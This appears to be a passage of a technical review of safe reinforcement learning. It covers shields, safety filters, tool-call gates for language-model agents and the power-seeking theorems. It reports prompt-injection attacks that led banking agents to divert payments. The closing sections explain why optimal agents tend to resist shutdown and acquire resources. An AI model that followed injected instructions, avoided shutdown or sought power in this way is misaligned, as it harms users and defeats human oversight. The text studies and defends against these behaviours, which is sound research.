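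The shield's interference is minimal only relative to the abstraction. If the engineer lacked information and marked square 3 as icy too, the deletion would continue and the shield would also keep the robot out of that square. That would still be the least interference possible under the model, but more than the real path requires. The theorem also doesn't limit how much reward the robot loses, which is unbounded if the only valuable parcel lies on the ice.

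### When the abstraction is wrong

Both guarantees depend on the abstraction. If the environment does something the abstraction excludes, the agent wins the game. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all such cases into a single "paradise state", from which the agent can no longer lose. Without this convention, the opponent could win every game by producing an excluded event, and the winning region would be empty.

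Under this convention, the robot on the cliff loses the shield's protection at the first evidence of a modelling error. Suppose the engineer does not know that square 4 is icy and writes in the model that reversing from it always leads to square 3. The winning region becomes {1, 2, 3, 4}, so the shield lets the robot drive onto square 4. The robot reverses and slides into square 5, a transition the model excludes. This puts the game in the paradise state, where every action counts as winning, so the shield allows all of them, including driving forward over the edge.

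*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests two fallbacks for such cases. Engineers can program a fixed emergency action, such as braking or landing, or restrict the agent to the least dangerous action available. Neither fallback restores the guarantee. The article also points out that a shield can keep a drone out of every state marked "collision" without ensuring that the vision system recognises an obstacle.

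### Experiments with shielded learning

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in five small environments. In the two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the agent steered a submarine that rescues divers.

| Environment | Rule | Time to compute the shield | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 grid | No crashes; no more than two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 seconds | Faster |
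| 15×9 grid with a moving opponent | No crashes | 0.6 seconds | Faster |
| Car circling a block | No crashes into walls | 2 seconds | Faster |
| *Seaquest* | Surface before the oxygen runs out; do not surface without a diver while oxygen is plentiful | Not stated | None |
| Water tank | The four-part rule | Under 1 second | Same final policy, reached sooner |

The shielded agents broke no rules, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the larger grid, only the shielded agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for unsafe choices found the best route. Agents that proposed one action at a time, or that received penalties, learned a worse one. In the smaller grid, an unshielded agent with a large penalty for unsafe actions never reached the maximum reward.

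Shielded agents also learned faster in later experiments. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a drone had to deliver a package while a second drone might try to hit it. The unshielded agent eventually earned about as much reward as the shielded one, but took several times as long and had collisions while learning. According to the article, the shield handled the hard part of the task, which was avoiding the other drone. *Seaquest*, by contrast, probably showed no gain because most of that game consists of things the shield does not handle. The article also says that shields can slow learning, because visits to unsafe states sometimes help an agent understand its task.

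These tasks are small, and the researchers could write down complete models of them. Even so, *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) shows that testing a trained policy is a poor substitute for a shield. The researchers trained more than 250 agents to steer around obstacles and picked the five best. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, but a program that checks neural networks mathematically found inputs that would make each one collide. A shield eliminated the collisions by overriding between 5% and 11% of the agents' actions. Checking every action made the system 31 to 40 times slower, so the researchers first proved which situations the policy handled safely by itself and turned the shield on only in the others.

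### Size and tools

The time needed to compute a shield grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the state and the action. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) avoids analysing every state in advance. While a robot drives down a corridor, the program works out which actions will be safe at the next junction, looking a fixed number of steps ahead. This makes large or changing environments manageable, but the agent may have to wait for the computation to finish. It may also reach a state where every action is dangerous, if the shield didn't look far enough ahead to prevent it. In the water tank example, a shield that looked only one second ahead would allow the fatal opening at level 97.

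Writing the model is the other obstacle. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) observe that researchers have studied shields thoroughly but seldom use them, partly because building one takes expertise in formal methods. Their Python library, TempestPy, computes the risk of every action in every state from a model, a description of the unsafe states and a risk threshold. It passes the result to the learning algorithm as an ordinary action mask. With the threshold at zero and an opponent who may do anything the model allows, the mask enforces an absolute prohibition. If no action in a state meets the threshold, the library allows the least risky ones, so the mask is never empty.

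The library also includes grid worlds and writes their models automatically. In one, a shielded agent soon learned to reach its goal without being caught by a patrolling adversary, while the unshielded agent was caught repeatedly throughout training. Users have to write the model for any other environment, and the current version handles only small state spaces because it lists every state explicitly.

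### Rules that change

A shield for one rule is of little use to a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves, because each obstacle adds a prohibition. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, consider a robot that sees only a small square around itself. At their coarsest resolution, the square has 400 cells, any of which may contain an obstacle. Computing a shield for every possible arrangement would require solving 2⁴⁰⁰ games. They instead compute one shield per cell in advance and combine the relevant ones while the robot moves.

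Taking only the actions that all the relevant shields allow can still lead the agent to a state where no action is allowed. Suppose a vehicle that cannot stop is approaching a fork, and one shield forbids the left branch while another forbids the right. Each shield allows the road to the fork because it leaves one branch open, but the combined shield forbids both branches. The program therefore runs the deletion procedure again on the combined shield, which removes the road as well. This is quick because most unsafe actions are already gone.

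Corsi and his co-authors also protect the robot from obstacles it has not yet seen, by treating everything outside the visible square as an obstacle. If the shield for a new view has no safe action at the robot's current position, the robot keeps using the previous shield until a later view yields a usable one. They prove that the robot then always has a safe action, provided that obstacles do not move, the set of possible prohibitions is known in advance, and the model of the robot's motion includes every disturbance that can occur.

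The advance computation took between 3 and 19 minutes, depending on the resolution. Each update during driving took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, up to five times faster than computing a new shield. The slower updates would be too slow for a real robot that moved in steps of a tenth of a second, as the simulated one did. The simulated robot had no collisions, but it sometimes got stuck, because a safety rule does not require progress.

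### Unknown dynamics

All of these shields need a model of the environment, which is unavailable in most reinforcement learning problems. Designers can instead estimate the transition probabilities from data and compute a shield as if the estimates were exact. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested such shields on tasks where the probability of a breach had to stay below a limit. With small or moderate amounts of data, the agents earned high rewards, but the shields often failed to keep the probability below the limit.

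Their own method computes a range for each probability, with 95% confidence that every range contains its true value. The shield must keep the limit for every combination of values within these ranges. It did so in all their experiments, but it lowered rewards when data were scarce. With very few samples, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the limit.

An absolute prohibition is harder to learn from data, because it requires knowing that certain events are impossible. Suppose a robot reverses a thousand times on the same square and never slips. At 95% confidence for this one event, the formula that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use gives an upper bound of 0.37% on the chance of slipping. More trials would lower this bound but never bring it to zero. To rule out slipping, the engineer has to add an assumption, for example that any event that can happen has a probability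 of at least 1%. A thousand trials without a slip would then be enough. The guarantee again depends on knowledge of the environment that the engineer cannot get from the data.

In *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), the agent learns about safety while it learns its task. The system trains one policy to pursue the reward and a backup policy only to avoid breaking the rule. An automaton tracks the rule, as in the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues. Before each step, the system estimates the probability of a breach if the agent takes the proposed action and the backup policy then takes over. If this probability is below a small allowance, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup policy acts. The allowances for all the steps add up to at most ε, so the total probability of a breach is at most ε if the estimates are right.

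The system can run in three modes, which differ in how they obtain the estimates.

| Mode | Source of the estimates | When the guarantee applies |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Known transition probabilities | From the first step of training |
| Model-based | Counts of the transitions observed so far | After enough visits to every state and action |
| Model-free | Learned directly, without a model | In the limit, as the estimates converge |

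All three modes assume that an action's danger shows up within some finite number of steps, as it does when a car has passed its last chance to brake. For the model-based mode, the number of visits required for each action in each state grows in proportion to

(H/ε′)² |S| log(|A||S|/δ),

where H is that number of steps, ε′ the tolerated error in the risk estimate, |S| and |A| the numbers of states and actions, and δ the chance that the guarantee fails at a given step. With 100 states, 4 actions, a horizon of 10 steps and both ε′ and δ at 0.01, this comes to about a billion visits, leaving aside the constant factor. They include visits to the dangerous actions, so the agent has to do many times over what the shield will later prevent. Only the exact mode protects the agent from the start, and it needs the same kind of prior knowledge as the earlier shields.

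The system did much better in practice than this bound suggests. On a set of small tasks, it kept the required level of safety almost everywhere, and the exceptions were mostly in the larger environments. Goodall and Belardinelli also built a version for video images, in which a neural network learns to predict what will happen next. They tested it on *Seaquest* with the rule that the submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, which requires an automaton with 31 states. It scored higher than the other methods they compared and had a low rate of violations. The 2017 shield had no violations in the same game under different rules, but it took the submarine's depth, oxygen and number of divers directly from the simulator.

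## How do runtime safety filters extend this to continuous control and software agents?

Masks and shields check each available action and decide whether to allow it. A robot that sets its own speed has too many actions to check one by one, because it can choose any of the infinitely many speeds between 0 and 3 metres per second. The engineer could limit each action to a few settings, but a robot arm with seven joints and ten settings per joint has ten million combinations, and fewer settings make the control clumsy.

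Krasowski and colleagues mask continuous actions by rescaling them to the safe range. If the agent picks an action 60% of the way along the full range, the program carries out the action 60% of the way along the safe range. Their version needs both ranges to have the same centre. For example, if a vehicle can accelerate at −3 to 3 m/s² but only −3 to 1 is safe, the largest safe range centred on zero is −1 to 1. The mask would therefore forbid hard braking as well as hard acceleration.

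A safety filter lets the agent propose any number as its action and changes it only if it is unsafe, often to the nearest safe number. The filter separates safe actions from unsafe ones with an inequality instead of a list of allowed actions, and this inequality must account for the future. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review that brings the main kinds of filter under one theory, distinguishes states that are not yet failures from the safe set, where the system can avoid failure forever. The largest safe set is the continuous counterpart of a shield's winning region.

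### A robot approaching a wall

A control barrier function describes a safe set with a single number h(x), which is positive inside the set, zero at its edge and negative outside. In every state x of the set, at least one available action u must satisfy

∇h(x) · f(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here f(x, u) is the rate at which the state changes under action u, so the left side is the rate at which h changes. The function α is increasing, with α(0) = 0. The condition therefore lets h fall quickly when the system is far from the edge, more slowly near it, and not at all at the edge.

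At each step, the filter takes the agent's proposed action u₀ and finds the action u that minimises ½‖u − u₀‖² among those that meet the condition. In many mechanical systems the action enters f linearly, so this is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly enough to control a moving robot.

Suppose a robot drives towards a wall and its action is its speed u. Let h be the distance x to the wall, so the safe set is x ≥ 0. The distance shrinks at the rate u, so with α(h) = 0.5h the condition becomes −u ≥ −0.5x, or u ≤ 0.5x. The speed limit is therefore proportional to the remaining distance.

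| Distance to wall | Proposed speed | Speed limit | Speed carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 1.5 m/s | 2 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 2 m | 1.5 m/s | 1 m/s | 1 m/s |
| 1 m | 1.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.2 m | 1.5 m/s | 0.1 m/s | 0.1 m/s |
| 0.2 m | −0.5 m/s (reversing) | 0.1 m/s | −0.5 m/s |

If the agent keeps proposing 1.5 m/s, the filter starts to slow the robot at 3 metres. After t more seconds the distance is 3e^(−0.5t) metres, which shrinks but never reaches zero. It is 1.1 metres after two seconds and 2 centimetres after ten.

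A larger coefficient in α would let the robot keep its speed for longer and slow down more sharply. But a real controller updates its action only at intervals, and Hsu and colleagues show that with an interval of Δt, α(h) must stay below h/Δt. At ten updates per second, the coefficient must be below 10. With a coefficient of 20, the robot could be driving at 20 m/s when it is a metre from the wall, and would hit it before the next update.

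Barrier functions can also enforce deadlines. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) uses them to make a learning robot visit moving targets on time, such as a charging station mounted on a vehicle. For a single target, the barrier function is the time left minus the longest time the trip could take. Suppose a drone has 60 seconds to reach a truck 100 metres away. It can fly at 5 m/s, wind may slow it by 1 m/s, and the truck may drive away at up to 2 m/s. In the worst case, the drone has to cover 100 + 2 × 60 = 220 metres at 4 m/s, which takes 55 seconds, so the barrier function is 5. If the drone explores for ten seconds and is still 100 metres from the truck, the worst case is a 200-metre trip, which takes all 50 seconds left. The barrier function is now zero, and the filter has to steer the drone towards the truck.

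### Momentum and the largest safe set

The wall example is easy because the robot can change its speed instantly. If the robot has momentum, its action is an acceleration, and "distance at least zero" is no longer a safe set. With brakes that slow it by at most 2 m/s², a robot moving towards the wall at 3 m/s needs 3²/(2 × 2) = 2.25 metres to stop, so at 2 metres from the wall it can no longer avoid a crash. The barrier function h = x also fails, because the distance shrinks at a rate set by the current speed, not by the acceleration the agent is about to choose. The engineer has to find a better function, which Hsu and colleagues describe as an open research problem because the known methods work only for restricted kinds of system.

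Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the largest safe set directly. It starts from a margin g(x), such as the distance to the wall, and works backwards in time from V_H(x) = g(x) with

Vₖ(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of Vₖ₊₁(f(x, u, d)) },

where f(x, u, d) is now the next state. The disturbance d stands for wind, worn motors and errors in the model, within bounds that the engineer states. When further steps no longer change the result, V(x) is the smallest margin the system will ever have if the controller does its best and the disturbance does its worst. The largest safe set consists of the states with V(x) ≥ 0. If one records only whether V is negative, the formula becomes the deletion procedure for shields: a state survives if it is not a failure and some action is certain to lead to a surviving state.

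For the braking robot without disturbances, V is the distance to the wall minus v²/4, where v is the robot's speed towards the wall. At 3 m/s, V is 2.75 at a distance of 5 metres and −0.25 at 2 metres. The filter allows any action that keeps V at or above zero and otherwise brakes as hard as possible. Hsu and colleagues call such a filter least restrictive because it intervenes only when the proposed action would immediately take the system out of the largest safe set.

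Such late interventions can make a robot jerk back and forth at the edge of the set if its policy keeps steering it outward. Where V is smooth enough, it is a valid control barrier function, so engineers can use it to slow the robot gradually. The larger obstacle is computation. The usual method stores V on a grid, and a system with six variables needs a trillion points at 100 per variable. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables. Neural networks can approximate V for larger systems, but a filter that relies on the approximation is not guaranteed to keep the system safe.

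### Predictive filters with a backup plan

A predictive filter checks actions by simulation as the system runs, instead of computing the safe set in advance. In model predictive shielding, the engineer supplies a backup policy, such as "brake", and a small set of states known to be safe, such as standing still. At each step, the filter simulates the proposed action followed by the backup policy. If the simulated system reaches the known safe states without a failure, the filter allows the action. Otherwise it carries out the backup policy.

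Suppose the robot moves at 3 m/s, updates its action every tenth of a second and is 2.6 metres from the wall. The agent proposes to keep going. After a tenth of a second the robot would be 2.3 metres from the wall, and it needs 2.25 metres to stop, so the filter allows the action. At 2.3 metres the agent proposes the same again. That would leave only 2 metres, so the filter brakes instead. Braking will work from here because the filter checked this in the previous step. The same argument applies at every later step, so one successful check at the start is enough to keep the robot safe forever, provided the model is right.

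The filter in effect tests whether the backup policy would succeed from the next state. The states that pass this test form a subset of the largest safe set, and the two sets are equal if the backup policy is the best possible. Full braking is the best possible response to a wall straight ahead. If the backup policy braked at only 1 m/s², the robot would need 4.5 metres to stop, and the filter would intervene about twice as far from the wall. If the backup policy can only brake, the filter also prevents the robot from approaching a pillar too fast to stop, even when it could still swerve. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three filters of this type by the situations in which each does not intervene.

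Some filters compute a new backup plan at every step. They search for plans that avoid failures and end in the known safe states, and choose the one whose first action is closest to the agent's proposal. If a filter finds no such plan, it continues with the rest of the last plan it found. It also keeps its plans some distance from every failure to allow for disturbances.

Hsu and colleagues prove a theorem that covers all of these filters. Each has a fallback policy, a monitor that approves an action only if the fallback would still work afterwards, and a rule for changing actions that the monitor rejects. If the fallback works at the start, the system stays safe under any policy. The filter might never use the fallback, but it always preserves that option.

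The theorem holds only while disturbances stay within the stated bounds. Wide bounds make a filter overly cautious. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that stopped trying to merge into moderately busy traffic and took the off-ramp instead.

### Masking, replacement and projection compared

Krasowski and colleagues tested three ways of enforcing the same safe set. For masking, they rescaled continuous actions and applied an ordinary mask to discrete ones. Replacement swapped an unsafe action for a random safe one, and projection swapped it for the nearest safe one. The agents had to balance a pendulum and stabilise a simulated quadrotor that moved in a vertical plane. The researchers ran five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each.

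All three methods prevented every violation, while the unprotected agents were still committing some at the end of training. The differences between the methods were clearest on the quadrotor task.

| Method | Effect on exploration | Result with the quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Same pattern, squeezed into the safe range | Lower average reward than replacement |
| Replacement | More random | Highest average reward of the three |
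| Projection | Concentrated at the edge of the safe range | Lower average reward and more interventions than replacement |

Projection replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, which always lies at the edge of the safe range. This tends to leave the system in a state where the next safe range is small, and several unsafe proposals in a row can shrink the range almost to nothing. When this happened, small rounding errors left the optimiser without a solution, so the researchers also needed a fallback controller. They advise against projection unless the engineer already has a barrier function or a predictive controller.

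A constant penalty for each intervention improved both replacement and projection, and agents trained this way earned more than the average unprotected agent. The ranking of replacement, projection and masking is less certain because it comes from two small tasks. Masking is simple and works well with discrete actions, so its poor result here may reflect the requirement that the safe range be centred.

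### Whether a filter costs performance

Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that an agent with a perfect filter can get as much long-run reward as the best safe policy. A perfect filter leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe one with a safe one. The agent therefore always ends up taking a safe action, so no policy can get more reward than the best safe policy. The agent can also match that policy, because every safe action is still available. As with a shield, standard algorithms still converge, so the agent can find the best safe behaviour without knowing that the filter exists, provided the filter stays on.

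The theorem's benchmark is the best safe policy, so a filter that rules out a high-return action, such as using the laboratory door, still lowers the return. It does not establish how fast the agent learns, and it requires the largest safe set, which engineers cannot compute for most real robots.

Oh and colleagues therefore tested approximate filters on a simulated car with more than 40 sensor readings. In one task the car drove to a goal between pillars, and in the other it circled as fast as possible inside a square of walls. A filter that simulated the proposed action followed by a learned stopping manoeuvre had no violations in any of five runs per task. A filter that relied on a neural network's estimate of V had some violations, though fewer than the unfiltered agents. With either filter, the car's final returns matched or exceeded those of an unfiltered agent whose episodes ended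 at the first violation. In the circling task, the agent with the simulating filter also learned much faster, probably because it wasted no time on crashes.

In both tasks, however, the best route hardly conflicts with the safety rule. The circle lies inside the walls, and the shortest path to the goal often misses the pillars. The experiments show that a filter need not hinder learning, but they provide little evidence about tasks in which breaking the rule would earn more reward.

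### Rules for tool calls

A language-model agent books flights, runs code or pays bills by calling tools. It writes the name of a function and its arguments, and a program around the model executes the call. A check on tool calls treats the whole call, such as "transfer 100 dollars to this account", as one action, whereas a grammar mask treats each token as an action. Like a filter, the check runs after the agent chooses an action and before the program executes it. But there is usually no natural distance between two calls, so the program cannot look for the nearest safe one. Instead, it blocks the call, refers it to a person or takes a preset action.

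*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for such rules. Each rule consists of a triggering event, conditions to check and a response. In the paper's example, a bank transfer triggers the rule, which asks the user for confirmation if the recipient is not a family member. Other possible responses are to stop, carry out a set action, or have the language model examine its own plan. Only some of these responses amount to a prohibition, since a user asked for confirmation can approve the action.

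Wang and colleagues found that rules written by people prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by agents that run code and all hazardous actions by simulated household robots, while adding milliseconds of delay. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules for the household robots, about 96% of the actions they flagged were hazardous, but they missed 29% of the hazards.

Companies usually already have written policies, such as "basic-economy bookings cannot be modified". *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) translates these policies into checks. A language model proposes rules, and an ordinary program repairs or rejects the faulty ones. While the agent works, the resulting gate compares each tool call and its arguments with facts from earlier tool results and the user's messages. It ignores the agent's own statements, so the agent cannot get past a rule by claiming that the customer has agreed. Each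 decision takes microseconds and needs no language model.

The program repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% of those for a shop. One candidate, taken from the clause "authenticate the user before any action", blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that the agent needed for authentication. Such a rule leaves the agent unable to proceed, as an empty mask does. Yu and colleagues also replayed the rules over old conversations to find any that blocked legitimate calls. During development, this exposed a rule that blocked 96% of one tool's calls in conversations where the agent had completed its task properly.

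They tested the gate on simulated customer service and on a banking benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data the agent reads.

| Setting | Measure | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Calls that break the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| Shop | Calls that break the policy | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Bank, under attack | Attacks that succeed | 46.5% | 0% |
| Bank, no attack | Tasks completed | 79.2% | 70.8% |

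The first two rows count only calls that change something, such as a booking, and only breaches of the clauses the researchers encoded for scoring. With the gate on, the airline agent made 116 such calls instead of 353 but completed tasks more consistently.

In the bank, the most important rule allowed payments only to recipients whom the user had named or had paid before. It stopped every payment to an attacker's account. It also blocked a legitimate request to pay a bill, because the account number appeared only in the bill. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent diverted a payment to someone the user had paid before, which the rule allowed.

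A rule about the order of calls, such as requiring authentication before any change, constrains a sequence, as LTL formulas do. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents a language for such rules and a method for enforcing them while the model writes the call, much as a grammar mask does.

A filter that checks the order of past calls still does not look ahead. An airline agent might cancel a ticket, which the rules allow, and then find that they forbid booking the only replacement. The filter would have applied the rules correctly to both calls, but the customer would have no flight. To prevent this, a filter would need a model of what can happen after each call, and neither *AgentSpec* nor *NOMOS* includes one. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) argues for extending the look-ahead of safety filters to generative AI.

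## What do the power-seeking theorems prove?

Masks, shields and filters leave an agent free to choose among the actions they permit. To know whether it will use that freedom to gather options, we need to know why an unrestricted agent would. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that persist unless counteracted. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot built to play chess. It can't play if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to resist being unplugged. More energy and matter would help it play better, so it has a reason to acquire them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), called the general idea instrumental convergence. Some intermediate goals, such as continuing to exist, raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final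 goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them, even if they don't value them for their own sake.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turn part of this idea into theorems about MDPs. They fix the states, actions and transition probabilities but leave the reward open, and ask which actions are optimal under most of the rewards the agent might have.

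### Counting what an agent can do

Suppose the delivery robot works in a smaller building. The storeroom has two doors that lock behind the robot. One opens into a closet with no other exit. The other opens into a hall, which connects to an office. The robot can stay in the hall or the office, or walk between them. Each room has its own reward, which the robot collects at every step it spends there.

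A visit distribution lists the discounted number of visits that a policy makes to each state. A visit now counts as 1, a visit at the next step as γ, one at the step after that as γ², and so on. With γ = 0.9, the robot's main plans have these distributions:

| Plan | Storeroom | Closet | Hall | Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the closet | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in the hall | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
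| Go through the hall and stay in the office | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 8.1 |

A plan's return is the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by the reward of its room. The robot could also walk back and forth between the hall and the office. That is never the only best plan, because settling in the better of the two rooms does at least as well. Turner and his co-authors call such plans dominated and can leave them out of their theorems.

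### Measuring power

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and they measure it by averaging over reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here R is a reward function drawn at random, V\*(s, γ) is the return from state s under an optimal policy for R, and E is the average over draws of R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets the reward of its current state whatever it does. Without the factor (1 − γ)/γ, the average would usually grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

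Suppose the reward of each room is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. In the closet, the robot collects the closet's reward at every later step, for a discounted total of γ/(1 − γ) times that reward. The factor in the formula cancels γ/(1 − γ), so the closet's POWER is the average of a single draw, 1/2. From the hall, the robot can settle in whichever of the two rooms has the higher reward, so the hall's POWER is the average of the larger of two draws, 2/3. If the robot could settle in any of k rooms from the next step onwards, POWER would be k/(k + 1), so each further room adds less than the one before.

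A state adds less to POWER if the agent can't stay in it. If the robot had to return to the hall after each step in the office, the hall's POWER would be (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 at γ = 0.9.

POWER hardly differs between states that the agent can easily move between. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent can move from either of two states to the other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 at γ = 0.99. For a patient agent, large differences arise from moves that are hard to undo, such as entering the closet.

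### What "most reward functions" means

The figures of 1/2 and 2/3 depend on the uniform draw. If only the closet ever had a reward, the closet would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore look for statements that hold whatever the rewards are. They take a reward function and list every way of reassigning its rewards to the states. This list is called its orbit.

The theorems compare two actions by the number of reward functions in each orbit that make only the first optimal and the number that make only the second optimal. Reward functions that make both or neither optimal don't count. The first action is optimal "for most reward functions", compared with the second, if its number is at least as large in every orbit. For POWER, the comparison uses probability distributions over reward functions, which one can permute in the same way.

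Take rewards of 10, 5 and 0 for the closet, the hall and the office, with γ = 0.9. The full orbit would also reassign the storeroom's reward. The table keeps that reward fixed and leaves it out of the returns, because the robot collects it whichever door it takes.

| Closet | Hall | Office | Best return through the closet door | Best return through the hall door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 90 | 45 |
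| 10 | 0 | 5 | 90 | 40.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 45 | 90 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 90 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 45 | 81 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 85.5 |

The hall door wins by four votes to two.

### The permutation argument

With any other rewards, too, at least as many reward functions favour the hall door as the closet door. If a reward function makes the closet door strictly better, swapping the rewards of the closet and the hall makes the hall door strictly better. After the swap, the robot can get everything by staying in the hall that it would have got in the closet, and the closet offers only the smaller amount that staying in the hall did. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so each one that favours the closet door is matched with a different one that favours the hall door. In the table, the swap turns the first row into the third and the second into the fourth. The last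 two rows also favour the hall door, because their reward functions favour the office.

The argument guarantees only that the hall door wins or ties. With γ = 0.1, the robot gives so little weight to later steps that the closet becomes the better choice in the fifth row. It is worth about 0.56, while the office, one step further away, is worth about 0.11. The hall door and the closet are then tied at three rows each. The hall door still wins in other orbits, for example if a single room has a reward and the others have none.

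Proposition 6.9 extends the argument to any finite MDP and every discount rate. It compares two actions in the same state. Its main condition is that the visit distributions available after the first action contain a copy of those available after the second. This means that swapping certain pairs of states turns every distribution available after the second action into one available after the first, as swapping the closet and the hall turns "enter the closet" into "stay in the hall". If the agent also can't return to its current state after the second action, then the first action leads to at least as much POWER for most distributions over reward functions. If instead the agent can reach the states that follow either action only by taking one of the two now, then the first action is at least as likely to be optimal as the second for most distributions. The reverse claims are false if the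 first action also offers a visit distribution outside the copy that is uniquely best for some reward function, as staying in the office is.

An exact copy is hard to find in practice. Suppose the second door opened onto a corridor where the robot could not stop, with the hall and the office beyond it. The robot could still get nine discounted visits to the closet, but it would reach the other rooms a step later and so get fewer than nine to either. No swap of states could match the closet plan to a plan through the corridor, so the proposition wouldn't apply, even though the robot's situation had hardly changed.

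### Where an agent ends up

Turner and colleagues avoid this difficulty by considering agents that are indifferent to delay. An average-optimal policy maximises the average reward per step over an unlimited future, which corresponds to γ = 1. Its score depends only on the share of time it spends in each state in the long run. Turner and colleagues call a list of these shares a recurrent state distribution. Staying in the office gives the office a share of 1, while walking back and forth between the hall and the office gives each a share of a half.

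Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of such long-run patterns, all available from the agent's current state. The larger set must contain a copy of the smaller one, and the patterns in the two sets must not share any state with the remaining undominated patterns. Under these conditions, average-optimal policies end up in the larger set rather than the smaller one for most reward functions. For example, suppose one door leads to two rooms, another leads to a single room just like them, and the robot can't come back. Average-optimal policies then tend to take the door to the two rooms. The length of the route no longer matters, so the theorem covers the building with the corridor.

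Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single end state, a state where the agent can remain forever. If the agent can also reach at least one other end state, then for most reward functions it is average-optimal to end up somewhere other than the first. With only one alternative, every comparison might be a tie, but with two or more, it is false that ending up in the first is average-optimal for most reward functions.

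An agent may still pass through an end state on its way elsewhere. For example, a robot can idle forever in the middle of a room, so that spot is an end state, but the corollary doesn't imply that the robot will tend to avoid crossing it. Shutdown is different because designers often model it as a terminal state, which the agent can't leave, so the agent can end up elsewhere only by never entering it. Average-optimal policies therefore tend to avoid shutdown if it is a single terminal state and the agent has other end states to choose from.

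Turner and colleagues illustrate this with *Pac-Man*, a game in which the player eats pellets in a maze while ghosts give chase. They keep the rules of movement but drop the score, so the reward can be any function of the state. If the player goes left, a ghost kills it and the game stops on a screen that shows the final position. The other directions lead to thousands of other possible endings. By the corollary, average-optimal policies tend not to go left. The player may still die later, because most of these reward functions favour reaching a different final screen rather than surviving longer.

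### What the theorems leave open

The results for γ = 1 concern where an agent ends up, and the best route there need not go through the most powerful states. Suppose a robot can go straight to a hall or enter a lobby first. It can stay in the lobby or move on to the hall, where it can stay or move on to an office. With uniform rewards and γ close to 1, the lobby has a POWER of about 3/4, because it gives access to three rooms, and the hall has about 2/3. But entering the lobby is optimal only if the lobby has the highest reward, which happens one time in three. Otherwise it only delays the robot's arrival at the best room. Turner and colleagues use an example with the same figures to show that the definition of POWER does not make seeking it optimal. POWER measures how much the agent can get on average, while the theorems concern how often an action is best. The two measures agree at a fork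 where the branches lead to separate sets of long-run patterns and one set contains a copy of the other. Turner and his co-authors think such forks are reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions.

The theorems also assume a finite MDP, an agent that observes the full state, and an optimal policy. Most real tasks hide part of the state, and learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments. The definition of POWER also relies on optimal policies. By this measure, anyone who can buy a lottery ticket has the power to win, because some policy picks the winning number. Turner and colleagues suggest replacing the optimal return for each reward function with the return of the best policy the agent knows about, while still averaging over reward functions. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) moves beyond MDPs and uses decision trees in which only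 the final outcomes have value.

Counting permutations also does not predict which reward an agent will have. The count weights every reward in an orbit equally, but designers try to specify good rewards, so some are far more likely than others. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that it may be hard to specify a reward that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

The theorems do not cover harm to other agents. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that a tendency to avoid shutdown is much weaker than a tendency to disempower humanity.

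### Agents that do not optimise

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) dropped the assumption of optimality. The permutation argument requires only that swapping the rewards changes the robot's choice, which is also true of many procedures that do not optimise.

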